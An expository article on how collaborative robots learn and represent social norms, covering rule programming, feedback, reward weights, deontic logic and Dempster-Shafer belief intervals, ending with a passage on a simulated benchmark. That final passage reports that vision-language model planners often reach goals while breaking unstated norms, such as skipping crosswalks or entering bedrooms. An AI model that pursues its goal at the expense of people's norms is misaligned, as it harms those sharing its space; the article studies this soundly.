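# How collaborative robots learn social norms and interaction protocols

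## Collaborative robots and the three ways they get their rules

A collaborative robot, or "cobot", shares a space and a task with people in a factory, hospital, school or home. It may be an arm that holds a heavy part in position while a worker fits the screws, or a machine that tidies an office kitchen. It must not injure anyone, but people also expect it to wait its turn, leave their belongings alone and hand over tools properly. These expectations differ from one household or workshop to the next, so the robot needs a way to find out what they are.

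### From the cage to the shared floor

For most of their history, industrial robots worked alone. Factories fenced them in because they moved fast, often with heavy or sharp tools. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, usually only authorised workers with special keys could enter a robot's cell, and only with the power off. Only those workers could restart the robot, on their way out.

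J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University, invented the first machines called "cobots" in 1996. These had no power of their own to move a load, so the worker pushed it while a computer steered. Today's collaborative robots have motors, but they slow down or stop when a worker comes near, and many limit the force they can apply. IFR notes that some are also easy to program, because the worker can take hold of the arm and lead it through the motion.

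Collaborative robots are still a minority of new industrial robots. IFR estimated that they made up 4% of the 381,000 industrial robots installed in 2017, or about 15,000, and 10.5% of the 541,302 installed in 2023, or about 57,000. Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication, cites a much higher figure from the research firm Omdia of nearly 150,000 shipped in 2025. IFR and Omdia are probably counting different machines, since IFR leaves out robots that work with people in places such as hospitals and commercial kitchens. For comparison, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 new industrial robots of all kinds in 2025.

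Outside the factory, the relevant category is the service robot, which does useful tasks for people or equipment. IFR (2026) counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, and IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports 20.1 million sold to consumers in 2024. Many of these robots share a room with people but otherwise have little to do with them.

The word "collaborative" describes how people use a robot, so the same arm can be collaborative in one building and not in another. The 2025 revision of the international safety standard for industrial robots drops the term "collaborative robot" for this reason, and Packaging News quotes the standard's statement that only an application can be collaborative.

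Collaborative robots also differ in how closely they work with people. IFR's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) describes a range from robots that share a workspace with workers but have no contact with them to robots that adjust their motion to one person's movements in real time. In the most common arrangement at that time, the robot and employee worked side by side and completed their tasks one after the other. A robot in that position can do much of what it needs to by reacting to distance. But distance sensors and force limits don't help it work out whose turn it is or who owns an object on the bench, so a robot that can't bruise anyone can still take a colleague's belongings.

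### Three sources of correct behaviour

A house-cleaning robot reaches for a seemingly unused mug to take it to the sink. Someone in the room says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot has to stop and decide how to handle mugs from then on.

The case comes from *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, in which Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a robot that learns who owns what and which actions ownership forbids. There are three ways the cleaning robot could have come to leave the mug alone.

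A robot's designers can program rules in advance. Tan and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids throwing away anything with an owner. Such a rule works from the robot's first day, without the robot having to make mistakes first, and anyone can inspect it. But as Tan and colleagues point out, nobody can list the right treatment for every possible object. A trash-collecting robot, for example, should discard an empty soda can but keep an unopened one, and should also keep a cherished photograph. A rule about owners also does nothing until the robot knows who owns what, and no designer knows in advance which mug belongs to which person. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues argue that neither programming nor training before deployment will be enough in places full of people, because robots will meet situations they have not seen and users whose preferences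 they have to fit.

The robot could instead learn from experience by watching what people do with mugs, trying things, and registering approval or annoyance. Nobody has to put the norm into words, which helps because people follow many norms that they would struggle to state. But people's reactions are ambiguous. If someone frowns when the robot reaches for a mug, the reason could be the mug, the desk, the time of day or the speed of the arm. The robot may have to annoy people many more times to find out which.

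People can also tell the robot a rule. One sentence can replace a long series of trials and cover cases that nobody has demonstrated. Whether the speaker gives a reason makes a large difference to what the robot can learn.

Working systems combine the three ways of getting rules. The robot that Tan and colleagues built accepts rules directly from a person and also infers them from individual cases of "allowed" and "forbidden". Both abilities depend on a vocabulary its designers gave it beforehand, with terms for ownership, colour and location. A robot without a term for ownership could not record that an object is Casey's, however often someone told it.

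### The machinery of learning

Roboticists describe what a robot has learned in terms of states and actions. A state is the situation as the robot perceives it, such as a mug on the desk, nobody in the chair and an empty sink. An action is something the robot can do, such as picking up the mug. A *policy* maps states to actions. Chai, Cakmak and Sidner, in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, write it as π(s) → a, where s is a state and a is the resulting action. The mapping may be a trained classifier, and a more explicit plan or program can capture the same kind of know-how. The cleaning robot has learned about Casey's mug when its policy no longer returns "pick up" for the state described above.

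While a policy covers how to act, a *reward function* defines what counts as a good result by giving a numerical score to states or actions. The learning robot tries to make its total score as high as possible. If it earns 1 point for every mug in the sink, it will take Casey's. Suppose it also loses 5 points for moving a mug that belongs to someone, and it estimates a probability p that this one does. Taking the mug then earns 1 − 5p on average and leaving it earns nothing, so the robot takes the mug whenever p is below one in five. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers the threshold to one in fifty. The robot's care for other people's property depends entirely on the size of this penalty, which a person has to choose or the robot has to learn. The related *value function* estimates the total reward the robot can expect from a given state onwards.

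To learn a policy or a reward function the robot needs signals from people. Baraka and colleagues list four main types.

A *demonstration* shows the desired behaviour as a set of state-action pairs, each recording a situation and what the teacher did in it. The teacher can steer the robot by remote control, move its arm by hand, or do the job while the robot watches. When the robot only watches, it must translate human movements into movements its own body can make, which roboticists call the retargeting problem. Demonstrations are intuitive to give, but each one covers few situations. They are especially uninformative when the norm is to leave something alone. A recording of a cleaner who deliberately leaves Casey's mug where it is looks just like a recording of one who didn't notice the mug.

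A *correction* shows the robot, after it has acted, what it should have done instead. For example, the teacher might push the robot's arm towards a different mug.

With *evaluative feedback*, a teacher rates the robot's action as good or bad, or on a numerical scale, without offering a correction. Baraka and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm can treat the same thumbs-down as a reward, as a label to predict, or as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than what the current policy would usually do. This feedback takes the teacher almost no effort to give, but it is vague. Two people may judge the same action differently, and one person may judge it inconsistently if they stop paying attention.

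The remaining type is *ranking*, in which the teacher orders several attempts from best to worst. Ranking helps when nobody can describe the ideal, but if the robot clears a table rudely in every attempt, the top-ranked one will still be impolite.

To learn rules from language, a robot also needs *grounding*, which means linking a word or rule to things it can perceive and actions it can take. Chai and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined household robot named Mia, which does not know the verb "grind". Its owner tells it to cut an onion in half, put the pieces into the blender and press the top button. Mia follows the steps, registers what happens to the onion, and can then grind a carrot. "Grind" is fairly easy to ground because grinding changes how the onion looks. "Casey's" is harder because a mug looks the same before and after Casey buys it.

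A *vision-language model* closes part of this gap. It is a neural network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and reason about it in words. Given a camera image, it can report a half-full mug beside an open laptop and add that someone is probably coming back for it. Its training also gives it a good deal of what people have written about mugs and offices. But the image doesn't show whether the mug is Casey's unless Casey has put a name on it.

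The robot still has to turn a description in words into movement. One method, which Baraka and colleagues credit to Ahn and colleagues, gives each of the robot's skills two scores. A language model estimates how well the skill matches the instruction, and a value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current state. The robot picks the skill with the best combined score. If the instruction is "clear the table", picking up Casey's mug would score well on both because it is relevant and feasible, but neither score measures whether anyone would mind.

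### Command, rule and explanation

What a robot can learn from an instruction depends partly on whether it is a command, a rule or an explanation. "Put it down" is a command. It applies to a single act and is complete once the mug is back on the table. "Don't take other people's mugs" is a rule, which covers a whole class of acts, including those with mugs the robot has never come across. "Because it is Casey's" is an explanation, which gives the fact that made the act wrong.

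The reason given for a command can affect what a robot should do later. Someone might say "Don't, it's hot" or "Don't, it's cracked" instead of "Don't, that's Casey's!" The arm should stop at the same moment in each case. An hour later, the hot mug has cooled and can go to the sink, the cracked one belongs in the bin, and Casey's should stay where it is until Casey decides otherwise. A robot that stored only the order to stop would have no basis for treating the three mugs differently.

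A robot also needs facts to apply a rule. To follow "don't take other people's mugs", it must know which mugs are other people's. "Because it is Casey's" supplies that fact about one mug but leaves the listener to infer the general rule, which people do without noticing. Tan and colleagues find three separate messages in "Don't, that's Casey's!": an ownership claim, a ban on one act and a general rule.

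Among the other sample sentences, "Don't throw this wallet away" is a command, "Don't touch dirty things" is a rule, and "Don't touch that wallet, it's dirty" combines a command with a reason. "This is my desk" only states a fact. A robot can use that fact at once if it already has a rule about other people's desks. Otherwise, it can only store the fact.

Learning from explanation, in the broad sense, covers learning from both rules and reasons, which, unlike commands, convey more than a verdict on a single act. Speech alone doesn't qualify. A shouted "no" is evaluative feedback given by voice, and "put it down" teaches a robot about as much as a hand that pushes its arm back to the table. Instruction without a reason is therefore close to learning from experience.

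In another example from Chai and colleagues, a general statement can replace several demonstrations. A teacher wants a robot to bring all the ingredients to the counter, in any order. Five ingredients can arrive in 120 different orders, and a demonstration shows only one of them, so the robot needs several demonstrations before it has grounds to conclude that the order is irrelevant. It can learn this at once from the words "in any order", provided that it can ground them.

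Robots can learn norms from the reasons people give them, but much of the research on explanation in robotics concerns the reasons robots give people for what they have done. The imagined robot Mia both receives and gives explanations. When its owner is teaching it to look after a car and says "you hold it because the funnel is too big", Mia turns the remark into a cause-and-effect relation it can use in planning. The owners also ask Mia "why" questions to check how it reached a decision.

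The directions meet when a robot refuses a request. In a demonstration by Tan and colleagues, Xuan stopped their robot from discarding an object, and the robot later refused Jake's request to discard it. If Jake had asked why, a robot that had stored only the ban could only have repeated it, while one that had also stored the owner could have named the owner. However, being able to explain a rule does not ensure that a robot follows it. A robot with a good language model can fluently explain why one should leave Casey's mug alone and still pick it up again the next morning if nothing connects the explanation to its policy.

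## What a social norm is and how a robot can represent one

The format a robot needs for storing a norm depends on what a norm is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. In the office where Casey works, "leave other people's mugs alone" is a norm if most of the staff do leave them alone and would object to a colleague who didn't.

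Malle and colleagues call these conditions prevalence and normative demand. People often criticise or punish someone who breaks a norm, but punishment isn't part of the definition, because a community may never have needed to punish anyone. The definition leaves open how many people are "enough".

On this account, a robot follows a norm only if it knows that people follow the instruction and demand it of each other, and acts for those reasons. A robot that leaves Casey's mug on the desk because its gripper can't close around the handle acts in line with the norm but isn't following it.

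### When people break the rules they insist on

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a system that learns norms from English sentences. The system records how often people do something separately from how people judge it, because the two can differ. Olson and Forbus point out that cheating is common, yet few people would call it permissible.

A rule can meet both conditions of the joint definition even if some people break it. If a fifth of students cheat, four-fifths still comply, so the ban on cheating counts as a norm. The definition is less reliable when most people break a rule that they still insist on. Suppose everyone in an office agrees that people should wash their own mugs, but most of them leave their mugs in the sink. The joint definition may then imply that the office has no norm about washing up, but the staff would still resent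 a robot that left its dirty mixing bowls there.

Malle and colleagues partly allow for such cases. They note that demand sometimes stays strong while compliance declines, and they want a robot to estimate the two separately. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which combinations of demand and compliance count as a norm, and a robot built on either view needs to estimate both.

Psychologists distinguish *injunctive norms*, which concern what people approve or disapprove of, from *descriptive norms*, which concern what people usually do. In the office kitchen, the descriptive norm lets the robot predict that the sink will be full by five o'clock, and the injunctive norm gives it a reason not to add dirty dishes. Descriptive norms also influence people. Olson and Forbus cite research by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, who found that people littered more where there was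 already litter. A robot that learned purely by imitation could pick up the same tendency.

### Habits, commands and values

Many people put milk in their coffee, but Malle and colleagues class this as a widespread preference because people don't demand it of each other. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people do expect others to follow it. A camera would record much the same thing in both cases, since many people do each.

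Malle and colleagues use an ice-cream stand at the beach to suggest some clues for telling social norms from other common behaviour. Everyone would rather be served at once, so each person who waits in line gives something up, which benefits the others. People also queue in much the same way, whereas they eat the ice cream in all sorts of ways. The best clue is how others react to someone who pushes in. Uniform behaviour alone is weak evidence of a norm, since people also all walk upright because of their anatomy.

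Olson and Forbus separate a norm from the sentence that expresses it, so a sign and a bus driver can express the same norm about eating on the bus in different words. A one-off command such as "put it down" also differs from a norm because nobody else in the office has to demand it. English uses "must" both for norms and for instructions about how things work, so a robot could mistake an instruction for a duty. "You must ask before you borrow the blender" expresses a norm, while "you must press the top button to grind the onion" describes how the blender works.

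Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity cover far more actions and contexts than a norm does. Two households may value respect for guests equally, though one expects guests to take their shoes off and the other would find that odd. A robot that knows only the value can't tell which norm applies. In *Alignment is social*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that developers should align AI with the changing norms of human societies instead of extracting people's values and embedding them in the system. She considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient for this.

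Norms have a practical advantage over values for a collaborative robot because people can check more easily whether the robot follows them. A nurse can see whether a robot waits its turn and correct it if it doesn't, but can't easily check whether it values fairness. Norms don't fit every situation, though. A norm against entering a flat uninvited shouldn't keep a rescue robot outside during a fire, and the robot would need some idea of the norm's purpose to recognize that exception.

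Norms might also be easier to learn than values because so many of them are prohibitions. A client expects a cleaner not to smash the vases, even if the contract doesn't mention them. The argument is that engineers are already good at getting machines to pursue goals and that serious accidents happen when a machine hasn't learned what to avoid, so a robot that had learned what not to do would at worst be useless.

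The argument works for vases but not for norms that require action. People expect a bystander to help someone who is hurt, and they expect a colleague who has finished with a shared tool to put it back. A robot can even break a norm by standing still, for example in a doorway that people need to get through. A list of prohibitions is therefore not enough. Still, norms usually leave a lot open. There are many acceptable ways to clear a table, and norms don't determine which is best.

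### Obligatory, optional or impermissible

Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, gives each action one of three statuses in a given context. The action is *obligatory* if one must do it, *impermissible* if one must not, and *optional* if neither holds. In Casey's office, washing your own mug is obligatory, watering the plants is optional and taking Casey's mug is impermissible. An action is *permissible* if it is obligatory or optional, and *omissible* if it is optional or impermissible.

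People don't always state a norm's exact status. Olson and Forbus observe that "you can eat in the kitchen" normally means eating there is optional, because a speaker who thought it obligatory would have used a stronger word. But someone who asks "can I eat here?" only wants to know whether eating is permissible.

In the scheme Malle and colleagues propose, each kind of norm affects the robot's planning differently. An obligation gives the robot a new goal, a permission lets it keep an existing goal, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal if one of the steps would break the prohibition. Checking every possible step against every known norm would soon take too much computing, so they suggest that the robot compare its goal with the short list of obligations for its current context and ask someone if the goal isn't on the list.

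The lists can be short because norms are so specific to their contexts. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms applied to only one scene. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, also tested this specificity by showing participants a picture of a library and asking whether various actions were permitted there. Participants accepted 99% of the actions that earlier participants had most often named for libraries, but only 43% of those named for other places, such as running on a jogging path. Across all the scenes tested, they took only about 1.1 seconds on average to accept an action.

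Norms also vary in strength. In four studies reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people consistently rank "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". A robot needs these grades when norms conflict. Sarathy and colleagues describe a person whose phone rings in a library. One norm is to answer when someone calls, and another is not to talk on the phone in a library. The person whispers "hold on" and takes the call outside, which violates both norms only slightly. A robot could look for a similar solution by scoring how serious each violation is, adding up the scores for each plan, and choosing the plan with the lowest total.

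Malle and colleagues propose recording a norm's strength on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). A robot could arrive at 0.5 because everyone agrees that the action is optional, or because half its teachers consider it a duty and the other half want it banned. Malle and colleagues therefore discuss adding a confidence interval around the number.

### Norms as logical rules

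The oldest way to represent a norm for a machine is a logical rule, such as "if X is in the library, then it is impermissible for X to yell". The rule separates the context, the status and the action, so the robot can look up what applies and a person can read what the robot has stored. The "if" needs care because in standard logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if X is in the library, X must yell" is true when the library is empty. Malle and colleagues mention an alternative to the if-then form that makes the status a direct relation between an action and a context.

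Rules can also cover timing, as in "pay before you leave". A robot with this rule can justify its actions in terms a shopper understands, such as "I had to pay before leaving the store", an example from Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. The robot can also recognise when two of its rules conflict and explain which one it suspended.

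Getting the rules is the difficult part. Programmers usually write them by hand, but Scheutz and Little built a program that extracts them from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. The program is deliberately strict. If every demonstrator does the same thing in a given situation, it records that action as obligatory. If they differ, it records each of their actions as permitted. It treats any action that wasn't demonstrated as forbidden. With these constraints, the simulated shopper learned to fetch a basket almost immediately and broke no norms while practising.

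But the extracted rules don't closely resemble social norms. After 1,000 demonstrations of walking to the baskets, the program had labeled an action "obligatory" for 278 of the 349 floor squares it had to consider. Supermarkets don't require customers to step in a particular direction from a given square. The demonstrator was taking an efficient route, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that their program can label the best action as obligatory when it isn't. This does no harm if the robot only has to copy good shoppers, but the robot would be wrong to correct a customer who took another route.

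### Norms as reward weights

A norm can instead be a number in the reward function, like the penalty of 5 points for moving somebody's mug. The robot then needs no separate mechanism for norms, because it weighs a violation against its other goals. A designer can set the number, or it can come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain people's behaviour.

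A robot that weighs norms against its goal can break them and still score well. To train their demonstrator, Scheutz and Little gave a simulated shopper 1,000 points for reaching the basket and took away 50 for each violation, such as bumping into someone. A shopper that bumped into ten people would lose 500 points and still end well ahead. This kind of learner also learns about the penalties only by breaking the norms. On the full shopping task, an untrained one could commit more than 50 violations in a single practice run.

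Some norms also depend on earlier events. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The patient gave or withdrew consent on only about one step in five. The researchers generated correct demonstrations and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from them. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of the steps.

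They conclude that a standard reward function can't capture a norm of this kind, because it scores only the present moment. Their experiment supports this only for rewards that score the situation without the action. The learner used such a reward, so the best it could do was to give care always or never, which is wrong about half the time. The simulated robot could perceive whether it had given care one step earlier, so the rule "carry on as before until the patient signals" would have worked, and a reward that scored the situation and the action together could have taught it.

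Kasenberg and colleagues make a more general argument that still holds despite this. A designer can always fix such a failure by having the robot track the missing fact, here the patient's current wishes, but a designer who knows which past facts will matter already knows most of the norm. The researchers concede that rule learners have a similar weakness, since somebody must first supply the terms in which the rules are written.

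Reward weights are least useful when a person wants to know what the robot has learned. Malle and colleagues argue that a reward learner can only report that an action was best, and "best" might reflect a norm, a preference or a convenient movement. A weight of −5 on moving a mug could mean that Casey owns it or that the coffee might spill. Such a robot also can't report a conflict between norms, because it has combined the weights into a single total by the time it acts.

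### Norms with a belief interval

A robot that learns from people will often be unsure whether a norm exists. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle keep the logical rule and attach an interval [α, β] to it, where α and β lie between 0 and 1. α is the support for the rule, and β is 1 minus the support for its opposite. A narrow interval near 1 means the robot has good evidence for the norm, and one near 0 means it has good evidence against it. The interval [0, 1] means it has no evidence either way.

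They tested the idea on people's judgements about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom. All participants accepted reading in the library, and the program gave it an interval of [0.63, 1.0]. Talking there, which 42% accepted, got [0.27, 0.64]. The program had no data on drinking there, so that interval stayed at [0, 1]. A single average would have put both talking and drinking near the middle, hiding the difference between disagreement and a lack of data.

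A narrow interval can still be wrong. Sarathy and colleagues also simulated a robot that couldn't tell which of the two rooms it was in when it was near the doorway. It counted some boardroom conversations as evidence about the library, and its interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78]. This interval is narrower than the other robot's because it rests on more observations, but it excludes the true value of 0.42.

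The intervals come from *Dempster-Shafer theory*, a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In ordinary probability theory, the robot would have to divide its confidence among "obligatory", "optional" and "impermissible". Dempster-Shafer theory also lets it assign confidence, called *mass*, to a set of these answers without dividing it among them. Mass on "permissible" supports "obligatory or optional" without favoring either, and mass on all three answers together represents "unknown". The masses from one source add up to 1.

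The lower end of the interval is the *belief* in an answer, which is the total mass that supports only that answer. The upper end is its *plausibility*, the total mass compatible with the answer, which equals 1 minus the belief in its opposite.

Suppose two teachers disagree about whether the robot may move papers on a desk. The robot represents Teacher 1's testimony as a mass of 0.7 on "impermissible" and 0.3 on "unknown", and Teacher 2's as 0.6 on "permissible" and 0.4 on "unknown". The more the robot distrusts a teacher, the more mass it puts on "unknown". *Dempster's rule* combines the two testimonies by multiplying each of Teacher 1's masses by each of Teacher 2's and assigning each product to whatever the two answers have in common.

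| | Teacher 2: permissible (0.6) | Teacher 2: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher 1: impermissible (0.7)** | contradiction, 0.42 | impermissible, 0.28 |
| **Teacher 1: unknown (0.3)** | permissible, 0.18 | unknown, 0.12 |

"Impermissible" and "permissible" have nothing in common, so the 0.42 in that cell measures the conflict, usually written K. The rule discards it and divides the other products by 1 − K, which is 0.58, so that they add up to 1 again:

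- impermissible: 0.28 / 0.58 ≈ 0.48
- permissible: 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31
- unknown: 0.12 / 0.58 ≈ 0.21

The belief that moving the papers is impermissible is therefore 0.48, and its plausibility is 0.48 + 0.21, or 0.69. The robot leans towards leaving the papers alone but is far from sure. Olson and Forbus count a norm as believed only when the midpoint of its interval is at least 0.9. The midpoint here is about 0.59, so a robot with that threshold would have good reason to ask a third person.

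Discarding the conflict can erase the effect of one teacher's testimony. If Teacher 1's testimony put the full 1.0 on "impermissible", the combined belief would also be 1.0, despite Teacher 2's objection. The rule also assumes that its sources are independent. If the robot counted Teacher 1's original statement twice, its belief would rise from 0.7 to 0.91 although it had learned nothing new. Sarathy and colleagues use a modified update, partly to handle conflict better. It mixes the old belief with the new evidence in fixed proportions, which the designer has to choose.

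### Peanut shells on the floor

Olson and Forbus describe a child on a first visit to Texas Roadhouse, an American restaurant chain. The child sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor and looks around to see whether anyone objects. Nobody does. This is apparently acceptable here, but the child can't tell whether it is optional or required.

Silence is hard to interpret because people rarely comment when somebody follows a norm. Malle and colleagues note, for example, that nobody gets praised for standing in line. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle explains that children learn to tell strict rules from mere conveniences by how severely others react when someone breaks the usual pattern. In the restaurant, nobody reacts. This is only weak evidence against "impermissible", because the other diners may not have noticed or may be too polite to scold a stranger's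 child.

A logical rule can express what the child has learned, because "permissible" covers both remaining possibilities, but it can't express how little evidence there is. The rule also depends on the program that writes it. Scheutz and Little's strict program would record shell-throwing as obligatory after this one observation, and would correct the rule only after observing a customer do something else with the shells.

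A reward weight does worse because the robot saw no penalty, so it might set the weight for dropping shells to zero, which is also the natural starting value for an action it has never seen. A more careful learner could record its uncertainty by keeping a range of possible weights, but it still couldn't tell whether the other child was following a custom or just enjoyed throwing things.

With Dempster-Shafer theory, the robot can put a mass of, say, 0.6 on "permissible" and leave 0.4 on "unknown". Its interval for "permissible" is then [0.6, 1], while "obligatory" and "optional" each stay at [0, 1]. If another customer then drops her shells into a bucket and again nobody objects, not dropping shells on the floor is apparently acceptable too, so this observation puts 0.6 on "omissible" and 0.4 on "unknown". The only status that "permissible" and "omissible" share is "optional", which receives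 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The two observations don't conflict, so the rule discards no mass. "Optional" now has the interval [0.36, 1], and "obligatory" and "impermissible" are both at [0, 0.4].

The robot has begun to infer that the custom is optional, which it could not have done from either customer's behaviour alone. The calculation depends on someone's decision to assign a mass of 0.6 to an unchallenged action. That mass should be higher in a restaurant where the staff scold people freely, and almost zero in one where they never scold anybody.

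## Perceiving the social situation

Which norm applies depends on the *social situation*, the combination of place, people, roles, relations and current activity. A robot that has learned that customers may throw peanut shells on the floor at Texas Roadhouse still has to recognise when it is in a Texas Roadhouse. It sometimes also has to notice what people there are doing, because most customers would probably hold on to their shells while a member of staff was on her knees sweeping that part of the floor.

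### What belongs to a social situation

The term "social situation" comes from social psychology. Michael Argyle and his colleagues described social situations as encounters between two or more people, shaped by the participants' roles, norms, goals and ways of communicating. Roboticists more often write "social context". Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, examined 58 robotics papers that used the phrase prominently and found that only four defined it. Two of those definitions covered only geometry, such as the positions and speeds of others nearby.

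Thompson and colleagues define the social context of an interaction more broadly. It consists of the attributes that influence the interaction, whether they belong to the agents, their environments or the associations between them. Agents are people, robots and sometimes pets. Associations include how far apart two people stand, which of them has authority over the other, and whether a person trusts the robot.

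The condition about influence separates a social situation from a list of objects. Thompson and colleagues apply it to an experiment in which participants ordered a robot to knock down towers of coloured cans. It matters that the cans form a tower, because the command makes no sense otherwise, but their colour probably doesn't matter. An object detector could output both facts without indicating that only one is relevant.

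A robot needs to know more about a social situation than how many people are present. In one example, a robot shows a visitor to a room in an office where two other people are working. Those two aren't part of the interaction, but if they look up, the robot and the visitor may lower their voices. Part of the situation can also be outside the camera's view. When a firefighter steers a robot through a burning building from a safe distance, noise around the firefighter affects how well the two work together, although the robot's camera shows only the fire.

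This definition is easier for a researcher to apply after an interaction than for a robot to apply during one. The researcher can vary an attribute in an experiment to see whether it matters, but the robot has to know beforehand what to look for. Thompson and colleagues also point out that robots can't directly observe some important attributes, such as people's mental states. Whether Casey still wants the coffee, for example, depends on whether Casey has gone to a meeting or gone home for the day, and a camera image of Casey's desk doesn't show which.

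### From a camera image to a changed plan

Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel from a counter where four people are standing. To behave acceptably, it has to do five things:

1. Detect the people, the counter and the parcel.
2. Relate them to each other. The people are standing one behind another, and all of them face the counter.
3. Identify the activity. These people are queuing, whereas four people in a circle would probably be chatting.
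4. Select the norm that applies, which is to join the end of the queue.
5. Change the plan. "Go to the counter and take the parcel" becomes "go to the end of the line, wait, move up, and then take the parcel".

A mistake at any of these steps can send the robot past the queue and straight to the counter, but the remedy depends on the step. A better camera helps if the robot overlooked somebody, but not if it recognised the queue and went round it anyway. A vision-language model makes the mistake harder to locate because it can go from image to plan in one pass. Researchers can still narrow it down by giving the model the result of one step, such as the fact that there is a queue, and checking whether it gets the rest right.

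Even detection depends on where the robot is looking. In *The World According to a Social Robot*, Sievers (2026) connected a vision-language model to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and tried it in five everyday scenes. Pepper noticed a large bookshelf behind one person and asked whether they liked to read. In the kitchen, it kept looking at the person it was talking to, so it couldn't see what was on the stove. Sievers tested only conversation, so the trial doesn't show whether Pepper would have followed any norms.

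### Learning the norms of a place by asking

An earlier approach simplified the problem by treating the type of place as the whole situation. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove a Pepper robot to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens on the Penn State University campus. At each location, Pepper turned its head to film the room and compared the images with the places it had learned. It then either named the type of place or announced that it was new, and the experimenter typed in the correct label. Pepper was right about four of the five new types and four of the five it had seen before.

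Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there. It chose what to ask about at random from its six possible actions, which included talking loudly, watching through its camera and walking around. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three because they expected people to find more questions annoying. From the answers, Pepper learned, for example, that it may talk quietly in a bathroom but not use its camera.

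Pepper stored the answers as belief intervals, following the method of Sarathy and colleagues, but it treated a single answer as certain, which causes trouble when two answers conflict. In the first library, the experimenter told Pepper that it wasn't allowed to talk quietly, so the interval for that permission became [0, 0]. In the second library, the answer was yes. Dempster's rule can't combine two certain and contradictory answers, because the conflict K is then 1 and the rule would have to divide by zero. Pepper's interval changed to [0, 0.5], which still favours the first answer, although the second deserves as much weight.

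By asking, a robot can learn the norms from somebody who knows the place. But the type of place is only a rough guide to the situation. A library during a book launch has different norms from the same library during exams, and Pepper would store both sets under "library". After two conflicting answers, it could not find out whether the libraries differed or something else did, such as what people were doing there.

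The experiment was also easier than real use would be, because the experimenter gave all the answers and based them on earlier research. Ayub and Wagner showed that a robot can collect norms room by room. They did not test whether it would follow those norms, for example by lowering its voice in a library, and left that to future work.

### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unstated norm changes what a robot does. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, a vision-language model acts as the robot's planner. It receives an image from the robot's viewpoint, a copy with the objects numbered, an ordinary goal and a list of available actions, such as moving to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone or waiting.

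In one task, the robot must reach a bin across a road, with a crosswalk in view. In another, it must clean the floor with a mop and should then put the mop back. The planner can break the norm and still reach each goal, but the researchers checked that every scene also has a solution that satisfies both.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all the scenes. They reached the goal in 67.4% of the 1,650 trials, followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The most common outcome, in 779 trials, was to reach the goal but break the norm.

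The researchers then repeated the scenes with hints. A category hint, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%. Stating the rule itself, such as "Remember to use the crosswalk", raised it to 63.8%. Even then, the models both reached the goal and followed the norm in only about half of the trials.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between tasks. Without a hint, the models never put the mop back and never washed the bowl after eating bread from it, although they reached the goal in more than 60% of the trials in both tasks. These norms require an extra action after the robot has reached the goal. The models determined when a task was complete, so they probably stopped too early.

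The models did better at leaving a host's belongings alone, with 56.0% compliance. That figure is inflated because the scoring rule only forbids picking things up, so a robot that does nothing also complies. The models achieved the full goal of asking for a drink while respecting the host's belongings in 34.0% of trials.

Stating the rule to the planner raised compliance with the norm against entering someone's bedroom from 0.7% to 71.3%, but compliance with the norm of using the crosswalk rose only from 37.3% to 38.7%. A planner that has been given the crosswalk rule doesn't need to select the norm, so the remaining failures there must come from another step, such as locating the crosswalk or planning a route over it.

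### Which step fails

To find out what kind of information was missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help on the same 550 scenes. The first was a human-written description that gave the relevant facts, for example that several people are already standing in line near the pickup point, but didn't state the norm. The second was five general norms that a search program retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular settings. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that the researchers had trained to predict the applicable norm from the image and the goal.

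| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Category hint | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
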